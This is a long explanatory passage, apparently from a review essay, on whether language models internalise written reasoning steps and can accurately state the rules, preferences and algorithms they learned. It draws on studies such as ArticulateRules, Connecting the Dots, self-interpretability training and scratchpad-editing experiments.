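In the network's first layer, attention heads each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collected the pairs needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues could read column totals from the network's activity much more accurately than from a network trained on answers alone, but as with Dalton's carries, the network may not use these totals. They also changed digits in the question and found that the expected digits of the answer changed, but that doesn't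 identify the steps in between.

Another network, trained to predict the running column total internally, reached perfect accuracy without training on written steps. Written steps may therefore help by leading a network to compute a useful intermediate value, rather than by giving it a sequence to copy.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested more directly whether a network copies the sequence, using counters that wrap around. A counter that wraps at 3 starts at 0, adds each input and keeps the remainder after division by 3. For the inputs 2, 2, 1 and 2, the written states are 2, 1, 2 and 1. A network could reproduce these states one per layer, or take a shortcut by adding all the inputs to get 7 and finding the remainder, 1.

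With the same number of parameters, wider networks learned to drop the written steps more successfully than deeper ones. Extra layers should have helped most if the networks performed one written step per layer. As the researchers removed steps, accuracy also fell on inputs whose totals were unlike those in training. Both results favour the explanation that the networks learned shortcuts rather than running the written procedure internally, and the second shows that the new method can be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

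In other settings, a network can keep the structure of the written procedure. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses parity, the problem of deciding whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. The written solution combines the digits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. For eight digits, this takes seven written results. The network does the same calculations, but each layer computes a whole round of pairs at once, so it needs only three layers. This is a mathematical result about a simplified training scheme, and doesn't show that a large model would do the same.

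Other successors to gradual removal replace written steps with vectors that the network computes and then reads back. *SIM-CoT* (2025) trains these vectors on each step, and contrasts this with methods that train them using only the final answer. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that, on logical problems, two such models nearly always gave the same answers without the vectors. Where the vectors did matter, the researchers could recover the correct written reasoning from them for up to 65% to 93% of correct answers.

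Patterns that look like reasoning can also appear where no reasoning is taking place, so they don't establish that the written procedure survived. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier work had taken as signs of reasoning also appear in comparison models that don't feed vectors back, and even in untrained models. Altering the vectors gave better evidence, and showed that their influence on the answer ranged from weak to strong. To establish that a network still follows the written steps, researchers would need to change one recovered step and check that the later steps and the answer change to match.

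## Can a model state a classification rule it has learned from examples?

Training on descriptions can teach a network to execute some procedures. The reverse test gives a model only examples of a rule, checks that it can apply the rule, and then asks it to put the rule into words. Here is a small version with invented lists, where the rule is "contains the word lizard":

| List | Label |
|---|---|
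| river lizard stone 4 lamp | True |
| garden coat 7 silver music | False |
| lizard window bread north 2 | True |
| winter snake door 9 plate | False |
| horse table lizard rain king | True |
| apple lizard house cold ring | ? |

The model first has to supply the missing label, True. In a separate prompt, it is given labelled lists again and has to state the rule. In a similar task, Reber's students could label examples but could not state the rule.

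*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces a large version of this test called ArticulateRules. Its prompts typically contain 32 or 64 labelled lists of five words or digits. The rules come from 29 templates, called rule functions, such as "starts with the word W", "contains a digit" and "does not contain the word W".

### Which rule is the model following?

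The lists above fit more than one rule. The snake rules out "names a reptile", but "contains the letter z" fits as well as "contains the word lizard". A model could get every label right by checking for the letter z, and "contains the word lizard" would then be a false account of what it does. Shanks and St John made the same objection to studies of people, who may have learned something simpler than the rule the experimenter asks about.

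Sherburn and colleagues therefore also tested models on lists altered in 15 ways, which they call adversarial attacks. Some replace the key word with a translation, a misspelling or a longer word, such as "parisian" for "paris". Others move the word, change its case or put a space inside it. A model that still labels these lists correctly is much more likely to be following the intended rule.

Testing a variety of rules matters because a model may not follow the rule researchers have in mind. Before any extra training, GPT-3 got more than 90% of ordinary lists right for only 5 of the 29 rule functions. Asking it to state the other 24 would reveal little about its self-knowledge, since it wasn't reliably following them. If the test used only one rule, a model might also name it just because it was the obvious guess.

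No finite set of test lists can show exactly which rule a model follows. A model might follow the rule "contains lizard or zyrpluk", but if the made-up word "zyrpluk" never appears in the test, its labels will match those of the rule "contains lizard". Sherburn and colleagues accept this limit and count an explanation as faithful if its rule predicts the model's labels on a wide range of lists. This is a weaker standard than requiring the explanation to describe the computation behind the labels.

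### Good labels and poor explanations

The researchers picked the three rules each model applied best when classifying examples. They then asked the model to identify each rule, first by choosing between two options and then in its own words.

| Model | Ordinary lists | Altered lists | Choosing between two rules | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
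| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

With 32 problems per rule, the last column corresponds to 1, 7 and 69 correct statements out of 96. GPT-3 shows the clearest gap. It classified almost as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state the rule, and it did no better than chance when choosing between two rules. Curie's low score is less informative because its results on altered lists suggest that it often wasn't following the intended rules.

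Some of GPT-4's advantage may come from training to follow instructions, which the GPT-3 models in this test had not received. The 72% covers only the three rules GPT-4 classified best, so it isn't an estimate for all 29.

Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow the rules more closely, using 300 problems with ordinary lists and 500 with altered ones. For ten rules, it gave the right label more than 90% of the time on both kinds of list. They asked it 200 times to state these rules, and it never succeeded. They trained it further on 500 correct explanations, always leaving out the rule they were about to test, but it still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules and above 15% on only one.

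Fine-tuning may have added a simple classifier that the model couldn't describe, though the study didn't test this. The classifier would map the list directly to the label, with no connection to the mechanism that produces explanations. This would be a small example of separate mechanisms for executing a procedure and explaining it.

The failure could also have less interesting causes. A model trained on hundreds of prompts that end in "True" or "False" may get worse at writing anything else. The explanations covered only ten rules, so there was little variety to learn from. The model's grasp of the rules was also weaker than its scores indicate. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training and then tested on it, accuracy stayed above 90% for only six of the ten rules with inserted spaces, and for three with added formatting. But this weaker grasp doesn't explain a score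 of zero, because the intended rule would have counted as a correct answer even if the model followed it imperfectly.

### Reading the rule off the examples

All these prompts, including those for the fine-tuned GPT-3, contained labelled lists. A model asked for the rule can therefore work it out from the lists, as a reader can from the table above, without using whatever process produced its own labels. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person needs 16 examples to deduce every rule in the set. GPT-4's 72% may measure its ability to infer rules from examples rather than its ability to report how it classifies, and the researchers say that their method can't distinguish the two.

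This also makes the fine-tuned GPT-3's failure more surprising. The prompt contained enough information for another reader to work out the rule, so the model didn't need access to its own computation to answer correctly.

A second model can serve as a control, like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, by inferring the first model's rule from the same lists and the first model's answers. The comparison is most useful when the first model has learned an unexpected rule. Suppose it classifies items by whether they contain the letter z, but "contains the word lizard" also fits the lists in the prompt. The second model would probably give the "lizard" rule, while the first should give the "letter z" rule if it is reporting its own. If the first model also gives the "lizard" rule, it probably inferred that rule from the examples instead of reporting the one it used.

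Researchers can also look for the difference inside the network. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary paper from Brown University, distinguishes two main possibilities. The model may form a single internal rule and use it both to choose the label and to explain the choice. Or it may form one rule to choose the label and then, when asked to explain, construct another from the examples and the label it has just given.

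To test this, the researchers asked a small Llama 3.1 model to classify objects by rules such as "blue or a circle". Before the model stated its rule, they swapped its answer from True to False or the reverse. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time, as expected if the model constructs an explanation to fit the text. But in another experiment, the stated rule also changed about 80% of the time when the researchers kept the same examples and only replaced the object to classify with another that called for the same label. This makes the 90% figure weaker evidence that the model was fitting its explanation to the swapped answer.

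The researchers also copied internal activity between a normal run and one in which they had disturbed the labels of the examples. With the two rules they tried, this could change the model's answer but never changed the rule it stated. They take this as strong evidence against a single rule shared by both tasks. However, for the rule "not a circle", the activity that affected the answer was at the words describing the test object. Changing how a network represents the object could change the label even if both tasks share a rule, so the result is consistent with either a shared rule or separate ones. The paper also notes that this model was probably too small to state rules reliably.

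*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) helps show where a rule learned from a prompt takes effect. Three models followed the rule less when the prompt kept the same inputs and labels but broke their pairing. The rule's direct contribution to the answer was concentrated at the label positions. A later forward pass can attend to those positions, so a model explaining the rule could reuse the results computed there. The experiment didn't test whether models do this.

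Agreement between a model's stated rule and its labels isn't enough to show that they have a common source. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) checked whether the rule GPT-4 stated would produce the labels it gave. The paper reports that the two were highly consistent, but also that the prompt asked for the rule before the labels. GPT-4 could therefore have chosen its labels by following the rule it had just written.

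Some models may have no rule to state. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, MIRAGE, in which models often classified new examples correctly without recovering the general rule. A model can do this by comparing a new case with similar ones in the prompt, and its claim to have followed a rule would then be false.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) raises the same possibility for text games, where models may succeed by retrieving examples they have seen. Models that stated the rules better did tend to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.85 for people. But stronger models may be better at both playing and explaining, so the correlation doesn't show that a model plays by the rule it states.

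### Functions known only from their outputs

A stricter test leaves the examples, and anything else that would reveal the rule, out of the prompt, so a correct answer has to come from what the model stored in its weights during training. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions, each named with six random letters. One training example might show that a function returns 6 for an input of 19, which is consistent with dividing by 3 and rounding down. The training data included about 5,000 relevant examples for each function but no definitions.

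The researchers then asked the model to define each function in Python. It gave correct definitions for most of the simple functions but struggled with those that both multiply and add. In a further test, it also did well on functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which are less likely to be familiar from pretraining. It could also invert functions, finding the input from the output.

A model might give a common definition such as x + 14 whichever function it is asked about. To account for this, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave each function's definition when asked about a different function. A model that chose among the 19 definitions at random would be right 1 time in 19, or about 5%. Fine-tuned models did substantially better.

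The model might still have recalled some training examples when asked and worked out the definition from them. The researchers think this is unlikely because GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 examples in the prompt and didn't let it write out its reasoning. If it couldn't infer the function well from examples in the prompt, it probably didn't infer it from memory. This is a good argument, although they chose tasks that would show what fine-tuning can do, and in their early tests GPT-4 made better use of examples in the prompt.

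Other data can give the opposite result. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports that models can use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they have learned it through fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models sometimes failed even to reverse a relation they had learned. A model that can't state a fine-tuned rule may therefore have a general difficulty using what it learned in new ways, rather than a specific difficulty describing itself.

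Names may also help a model state what it has learned. In another version of the experiment, GPT-3.5 learned a mixture of two unnamed functions and had to pick them from a list. It beat the baseline but did poorly overall. The rules in ArticulateRules had no names either, and Sherburn and colleagues used far fewer training problems. These differences could partly explain why GPT-3 failed to state the rules.

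Treutlein and colleagues' result is direct evidence against the claim that networks must learn to explain a procedure and to execute it from different material. Fine-tuning supplied only examples of what each function does, yet the model learned to state a definition it had never seen paired with the function's name. It still relied on pretraining for the general ideas of addition and division and how to write a Python function.

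A correct definition of a learned function doesn't explain how the model computes it. "It adds 14" is correct whether the network carries digits, combines an approximate calculation with an exact one, or does something else.

### Rules trained into newer models

Two experiments with newer, fairly small models had less success. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong that appears to date from early 2026, trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve tasks without writing out intermediate steps. In one task, the prompt gives a number for each of several Greek letters and a colour for each of several numbers. If alpha is 9, delta is 4 and the number 5 is red, the answer for alpha and delta is red. The model has to learn from examples to subtract. Memorising answers doesn't help, because the assigned numbers and colours change every time.

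The trained models generally couldn't give a correct reason for their answers and often invented one. In chess and an unfamiliar board game, their play improved but their explanations did not. They could sometimes state the rule for sorting numbers in increasing order, but most people would guess that rule first.

In another version of the colour task, the researchers made the rule addition instead of subtraction, and the model often stated it correctly. They later found that the model had guessed addition about as often before any training. Without that check, they might have reported that the model could describe the rule it had learned.

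These failures have several possible causes. The board game has only 480 positions, so a model could have memorised many good moves without learning the rules. The researchers found that the models often learned their tasks narrowly, and that long training on chess damaged their ability to explain anything about chess. The subtraction task is better evidence of a dissociation, because a model needs the intermediate difference to find the colour. But the researchers inferred that step from the task and did not find it inside the network.

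Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, used a rule simpler to state. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Training raised the share of dishes for which it avoided all five from 4% to about 90%. When he asked which ingredients it would avoid but a traditional chef would use, its answers included an average of 0.16 of the five after training on example recipes, and 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

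The untrained model had named 0.48, but only by guessing, since it wasn't avoiding these ingredients. The guessing was even clearer when a question told models they had been trained to avoid certain ingredients. The untrained model then named at least one of the five in 65% of its answers, compared with about 19% for the trained models.

The trained models did worse than guessing because they had learned to avoid the words as well as the ingredients. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the share of answers that included at least one of the five avoided ingredients fell from 93% to 36% after training on recipes and to 14% after reinforcement learning. If training has made a model unlikely to write "garlic", it is also unlikely to list garlic among the things it avoids. Adding 20 correct self-descriptions to 900 recipes didn't help, although 20 is very few. *Introspection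 Adapters* (2026) tries a similar approach on a larger scale, training one add-on to report the behaviours of many fine-tuned models.

The model could still predict its own choices. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. He concludes that the model has access to the constraint and fails only when it has to list what it avoids. But naming ingredients is already much of writing a recipe, so the predictions may be another instance of the trained behaviour, with no separate knowledge of a rule behind them.

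Models seem to do better when the rule amounts to a familiar trait. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models trained to choose risky options could sometimes report this, for instance by saying "I am risky". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code could say "The code I write is insecure". A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that human text makes it easy to connect such traits with the choices that express them. Risk-takers are a recognisable kind of person, unlike people who subtract Greek letters to find a colour.

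No one appears to have published a rerun of either ArticulateRules or *Connecting the Dots* on the leading models of 2026. Newer models can probably state simple rules well when the examples are in the prompt. In the Brown paper, the open models Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B outperformed GPT-4 at stating rules and labelling consistently with them, though the researchers graded GPT-4 by a slightly different method. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, GPT-5.4-mini was the clearest case of a model that both stated the rules and played efficiently.

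The recent failures on rules that a model has to recall from its weights come from models with 8 billion and about 20 billion parameters, and much larger models may not fail in the same way. The subtraction task would be worth repeating with larger models if researchers first record how often the untrained model guesses "subtract".

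## Can models be trained to report how they compute?

A model that says it carried the 1 may be imitating people, but imitation is a much weaker explanation when the correct report is an arbitrary fact about that particular model. For example, researchers could train a model to choose between condos according to randomly drawn numbers. No human text links those numbers to the model's choices, so the model couldn't learn to report them correctly by imitating people.

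As with rules learned from examples, researchers have to keep the fact out of the prompt and check how often a model without the training would guess it. Even then, an accurate report shows only that training left the information somewhere in the network. The network could use one version of it to choose and another to report.

### Preferences drawn at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this design with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing between condos, and gave each one a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. A decision-maker prefers the option with the higher score:

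score = w₁ × a₁ + … + w₅ × a₅

Here w₁ to w₅ are the weights, and a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. As an example with only two attributes and invented numbers, suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 40 and ceiling height a weight of −80. A large condo with high ceilings (1 and 0.9) scores 40 − 72 = −32. A small one with low ceilings (0.2 and 0.1) scores 8 − 8 = 0, so Macbeth takes the small one, the opposite of what common sense would suggest.

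The models trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker and never saw the weights. After training, the weights behind their own choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy.

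A correlation of 0.54 means the actual weights account for about 29% of the variation in the reports. Training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised this share to about 55% for the other half. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, or about 64% of the variation.

This training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, but that is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model's idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would like presumably comes from human text, so another model could guess it. The training may have taught the models to turn such guesses into more accurate numbers. For the main result, Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models' reports came from introspection, and they suggest that learning to choose in a certain way might also have made the models tend to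 give matching reports.

### Models that describe their own tendencies

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to take risks could report this tendency. It tested several such tendencies without any clue in the prompt. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. The table gives the share of answers that reflected the trained behaviour.

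| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring a gamble to a certain reward | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" without saying it first | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| The same game with "spring" | The same | 68% |

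The high scores on the first two questions are unlikely to be just what the models would say anyway, even though each question has only two possible answers. In a further test, the researchers applied the internal change produced by one kind of training to questions about the other, and only 10% to 22% of answers matched.

A simple mechanism could explain why the choices and the self-descriptions agree in the risk experiment. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that fine-tuning did little more than add one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. In a model trained to play safe, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". A general push towards caution would make a model choose the safe option and answer "safety" when asked what it prefers. The report and the choice would then have the same cause, even though the model had not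 examined how it chooses.

Pushing a model towards a familiar concept can't easily convey how it performs a calculation, because the explanation is a series of steps and may have no familiar name. Such a push also doesn't amount to a general skill of self-description. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

### Interpretability tools as an answer key

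In these experiments, the researchers knew the correct report because they had trained the behaviour into the model. Li and colleagues instead took the correct reports from interpretability tools, so they could also ask about computation that ordinary training had produced. They trained models on three kinds of question:

- **What does a feature respond to?** A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the description "city names". The correct answers were existing labels for a large set of features. The researchers could also score a description by having another model predict from it where the feature would be active, then comparing the prediction with the feature's real activity.
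- **What would an internal change do?** The researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The correct answer was whether the output changed and, if so, to what.
- **Did this part of the input matter?** They added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, then removed it and recorded what the model answered without it.

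For the first two kinds, the researchers inserted the relevant vector into the prompt in place of a word. The model therefore had to interpret activity it was given, which is easier than finding that activity in its own computation.

| Question | Model explaining itself | Different model explaining it | No explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
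| What an internal change would do | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Whether the hint mattered | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The first row is about features of Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen3-8B as the different model. In the other rows, the two models swap roles, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies both whether the output changes and what it becomes.

Training made a clear difference. Before it, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer actually changed in about half. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* similarly found that, without special training, none of eight open models reported changes to their computation well enough to detect them.

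### Why would a model explain itself best?

When two models are trained on the same correct answers about one of them, and that model still explains itself better than the other explains it, its advantage must come from something it had before the training. *Looking Inward* (2024) used this comparison to test whether models could predict their own behaviour. One model might simply be better at the task, so the experiment trained pairs of models to predict each other. Every model predicted itself more accurately than the others predicted it.

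For descriptions of features, the advantage seems to come from familiarity with the vectors, which a closely related model can share. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, scored 77.0 on the features of Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained the component that converted the smaller model's vectors into its own format. Familiarity also reduces the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66%.

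To say what Qwen3-8B would choose without the hint, Qwen can work out the question without it, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has to guess. This would explain why the gap between them is widest on the hint question, at 25 points. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes the same point about models that predict their own behaviour. As with 36 + 59, this simulation gives the right answer without revealing the steps.

### One description or two?

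Training a network to report how it computes might make its reports depend on the computation, or it might teach the network a separate description that happens to match. In both cases, the reports are accurate as long as the computation stays the same. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the computation and checking whether the reports change accordingly.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, did this with very simple reports. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active a single neuron had been at a particular word, using an added output layer that gave a number. On ordinary text, the reports were accurate. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. Combining the two tests separates three cases:

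| Report matches the natural value | Report follows the overwritten value | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model predicts the neuron's activity from other information |
| No | Yes | The model detects a disturbance but can't report normal activity |
| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the neuron |

The reports partly followed the overwritten value for neurons in early layers at words close to the question, with correlations as high as 0.86, but did no better than chance for neurons in late layers at earlier words. In the late-layer cases, the model had learned a separate way to predict the neuron's activity that didn't depend on its actual value, which an accuracy score can't reveal.

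Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by training the model to report the neuron's value both when it occurred naturally and when they had overwritten it with a random one. The reports then matched the neuron's value in most places and became more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the skill did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training.

Models' reports of how hints influence them seem more closely connected to their behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers, using target explanations that described the model before training. The training penalised changes in the model's behaviour, but some happened anyway. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in three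 tasks. If it had only learned a fixed description of itself, its explanations would have fitted the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

The result held even when the training explanations came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

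Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity between questions at many places in the network. The effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. The link between explanation and behaviour therefore looks real, but simulation could account for it. If a model works out its answers with and without a hint and bases its explanation on them, the explanation will change as soon as those answers do, and the places that affect the answers will also affect the explanation.

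How accurately a model reports randomly drawn preferences seems to depend on where in the network they are stored. Atkinson and colleagues undid the fine-tuning layer by layer and found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the model that reported them accurately than in the version that chose well but reported badly. When they then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, its reports were markedly more accurate than when they trained every layer. Perhaps the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use only information that arrives early enough.

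This would fit Tang and colleagues' difficulty with late layers. A later forward pass can use attention to retrieve an earlier result only in layers above the one that produced it. If a late layer produced the result, few layers remain for turning it into a report.

Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether choosing and reporting used the same weights. They ranked the fine-tuned weights by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured the effect on the other task. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the effect. Across the group, this is good evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism, but individual models varied a lot. The researchers suggest that an accurate model with little sharing might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right report without using the process it describes.

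### Reports of a multi-step algorithm

None of these experiments trains or tests a model's ability to report a multi-step algorithm, and no published study appears to have done so. Li and colleagues' question about internal changes comes closest, but it covers only the effect of one change on one answer. A model could learn to predict many such effects without being able to describe the order of its steps.

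An algorithm is also harder to use as an answer key, because researchers would have to establish it from the network's circuits. Dalton's attempts to switch carries show that this is still difficult for large models.

*Introspection Adapters* suggests a way to start training models to report how they compute. It trains a single add-on to make many fine-tuned copies of a model state their behaviours, then tests it on copies left out of the training. Reciting a memorised description would not work on these copies, because the add-on has to produce a different report for each one.

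Researchers could train copies of a model to use different methods of addition instead of different behaviours. Some copies would carry from right to left, some would work from left to right like Quirke and colleagues' small networks, and others would combine an estimate of the sum with its last digit. After checking each copy's circuit, the researchers would train the add-on on most of the methods and test it on one left out of training. An add-on that repeated the textbook account people give would score low, because that account would be wrong for most copies.

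Researchers could then retrain one copy of the model to add by a different method, without training it further on reports. If the copy still described the old method, its report would be a separate learned description. If the report changed to match the new method, they would still need a control, because retraining can disturb a report directly. They could give a second copy the same amount of training on the method it already used, and its report should stay the same.

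## When a model writes out its steps, is the stated algorithm the one it runs?

People mostly see models do arithmetic with the steps written out. A carried 1 in that text may help produce the answer, and if it does, the model executes the procedure partly by stating it. But correct steps don't prove this, because a model could write them and get its answer some other way.

### How text becomes part of the computation

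Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give a formula for how a model's own tokens become its input, which in words is

text after step i = text after step i − 1, followed by F(text after step i − 1).

Here F is the whole network, which takes a text and returns one new token. Later passes can therefore use a written carry, but they can also use anything else the network computed earlier.

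Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced the name "scratchpad" for intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Models at the time could write a program that solved a task but often couldn't execute it themselves to predict its output. The researchers suspected that part of the problem was having to do everything in one forward pass, so they trained models to write the steps first.

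For 29 + 57, their scratchpad contained roughly this:

| Digits still to add | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 29 + 57 | | 0 |
| 2 + 5 | 6 | 1 |
| | 86 | 0 |

To write the second row, the model has to compute 9 + 7 = 16, write 6 and carry 1. For the third, it computes 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 and puts the 8 in front of the 6.

The researchers trained models with up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models learned to add with a scratchpad, while models that had to answer directly failed at every size. On longer sums, with nine or ten digits, direct answers failed completely, but answers with a scratchpad improved as the models got larger.

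Scratchpads also helped a 137-billion-parameter model execute programs. The model wrote each line of code as it was executed, along with the value of every variable. On simple generated programs, this raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. On programs written by people, the model at first solved 5.1% of tasks with the scratchpad, compared with 10.3% by direct prediction, because there were only 374 training tasks. With much more training data, the scratchpad model solved 26.6%. For 24.6% of tasks, it got every line right on all three test inputs, so correct outputs usually came with correct steps. That would be expected if the steps produced the outputs, but it doesn't prove that they did.

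To test whether the extra information in the training examples could explain the improvement, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad, so the benefit seems to come from having the steps available while answering. However, later researchers kept more of the benefit by removing the steps gradually.

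### Changing the carry

A researcher can test whether a model uses a written step by changing that step. For example, in a scratchpad for 29 + 57, the researcher replaces the carried 1 with a 0, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model uses the written carry, it adds 2 + 5 + 0 = 7 and answers 76. If it has already computed the sum silently, it still answers 86.

An answer of 76 is the more informative result, because 86 has several possible explanations:

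| What the model does after the edit | Answer |
|---|---|
| Uses the written carry | 76 |
| Uses a sum it computed silently | 86 |
| Works out the carry again from 9 + 7 | 86 |
| Points out the mistake and corrects it | 86 |

Deleting the later text is important. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step while leaving the rest of the reasoning in place rarely made a meaningful difference. The model could probably recover the answer from other steps. In the addition example, a model that can still see "86" in the third row may copy it.

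In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to write out every digit and carry in long multiplication. ("Chain of thought" means written reasoning steps.) Without written steps, the model started having difficulty when both numbers had three digits, but with them its accuracy was nearly perfect. Deleting words such as "digit" and "carry" from the training examples while keeping the numbers made little difference, so the steps apparently helped by storing intermediate results.

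The researchers then changed one number in the working for products of two four-digit numbers. In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. It had computed 3 × 7 = 21 and written the digit 1 and a carry of 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4, so the next column should be 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, which changes the tens digit of the result from 5 to 7. The model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered carry required.

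Other edits failed. In one, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next written digit changed to match, but the result of the line did not. The model seems to have copied 7967 from the question, as a person would, instead of assembling the result from the digits it had just written. Such shortcuts, usually when multiplying by 0 or 1, were the most common reason for an edit to fail. The written algorithm therefore described how the model computed some lines of the working but not others.

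### Which problems need written steps?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one forward pass it can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Writing a token lets the model do more steps in sequence, because the next pass can start from the result of the last.

To find out how much this helps, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) which yes-or-no problems an idealised transformer can solve for questions of any length n, depending on how many tokens it may write first. The second row of the table uses a stricter limit from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025).

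| Tokens written before answering | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Also any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the question once |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

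Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times and asks for their final order. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so tracking the current order requires a machine with 120 states. If some widely believed conjectures about computational complexity are true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for every n without writing out intermediate steps. With a scratchpad, such a transformer can write the order after each rearrangement and use it, together with the next rearrangement, to work out the new order.

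These results describe which problems a transformer can solve, but are less informative about whether it can follow a familiar algorithm in a reasonable number of steps. Earlier proofs had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To look up a distant value, the machine has to move along the tape one cell at a time. A textbook algorithm with t steps can therefore take around t² steps on a Turing machine.

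*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete et al., 2026) avoids this by having the transformer keep a log. Whenever the algorithm changes a value in memory, the transformer writes down the address and the new value. To read the value later, it uses attention to find the most recent entry with that address. An algorithm that runs for t steps takes roughly t × (log t)² tokens, provided the input is no longer than t. For a million steps, that is about 400 million tokens instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Written text can therefore serve as working memory for ordinary algorithms such as sorting.

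The proof is about idealised transformers. In one version, the network must get wider as the problem gets longer. The fixed-width versions either pass vectors instead of tokens between steps or add a component that ordinary transformers lack.

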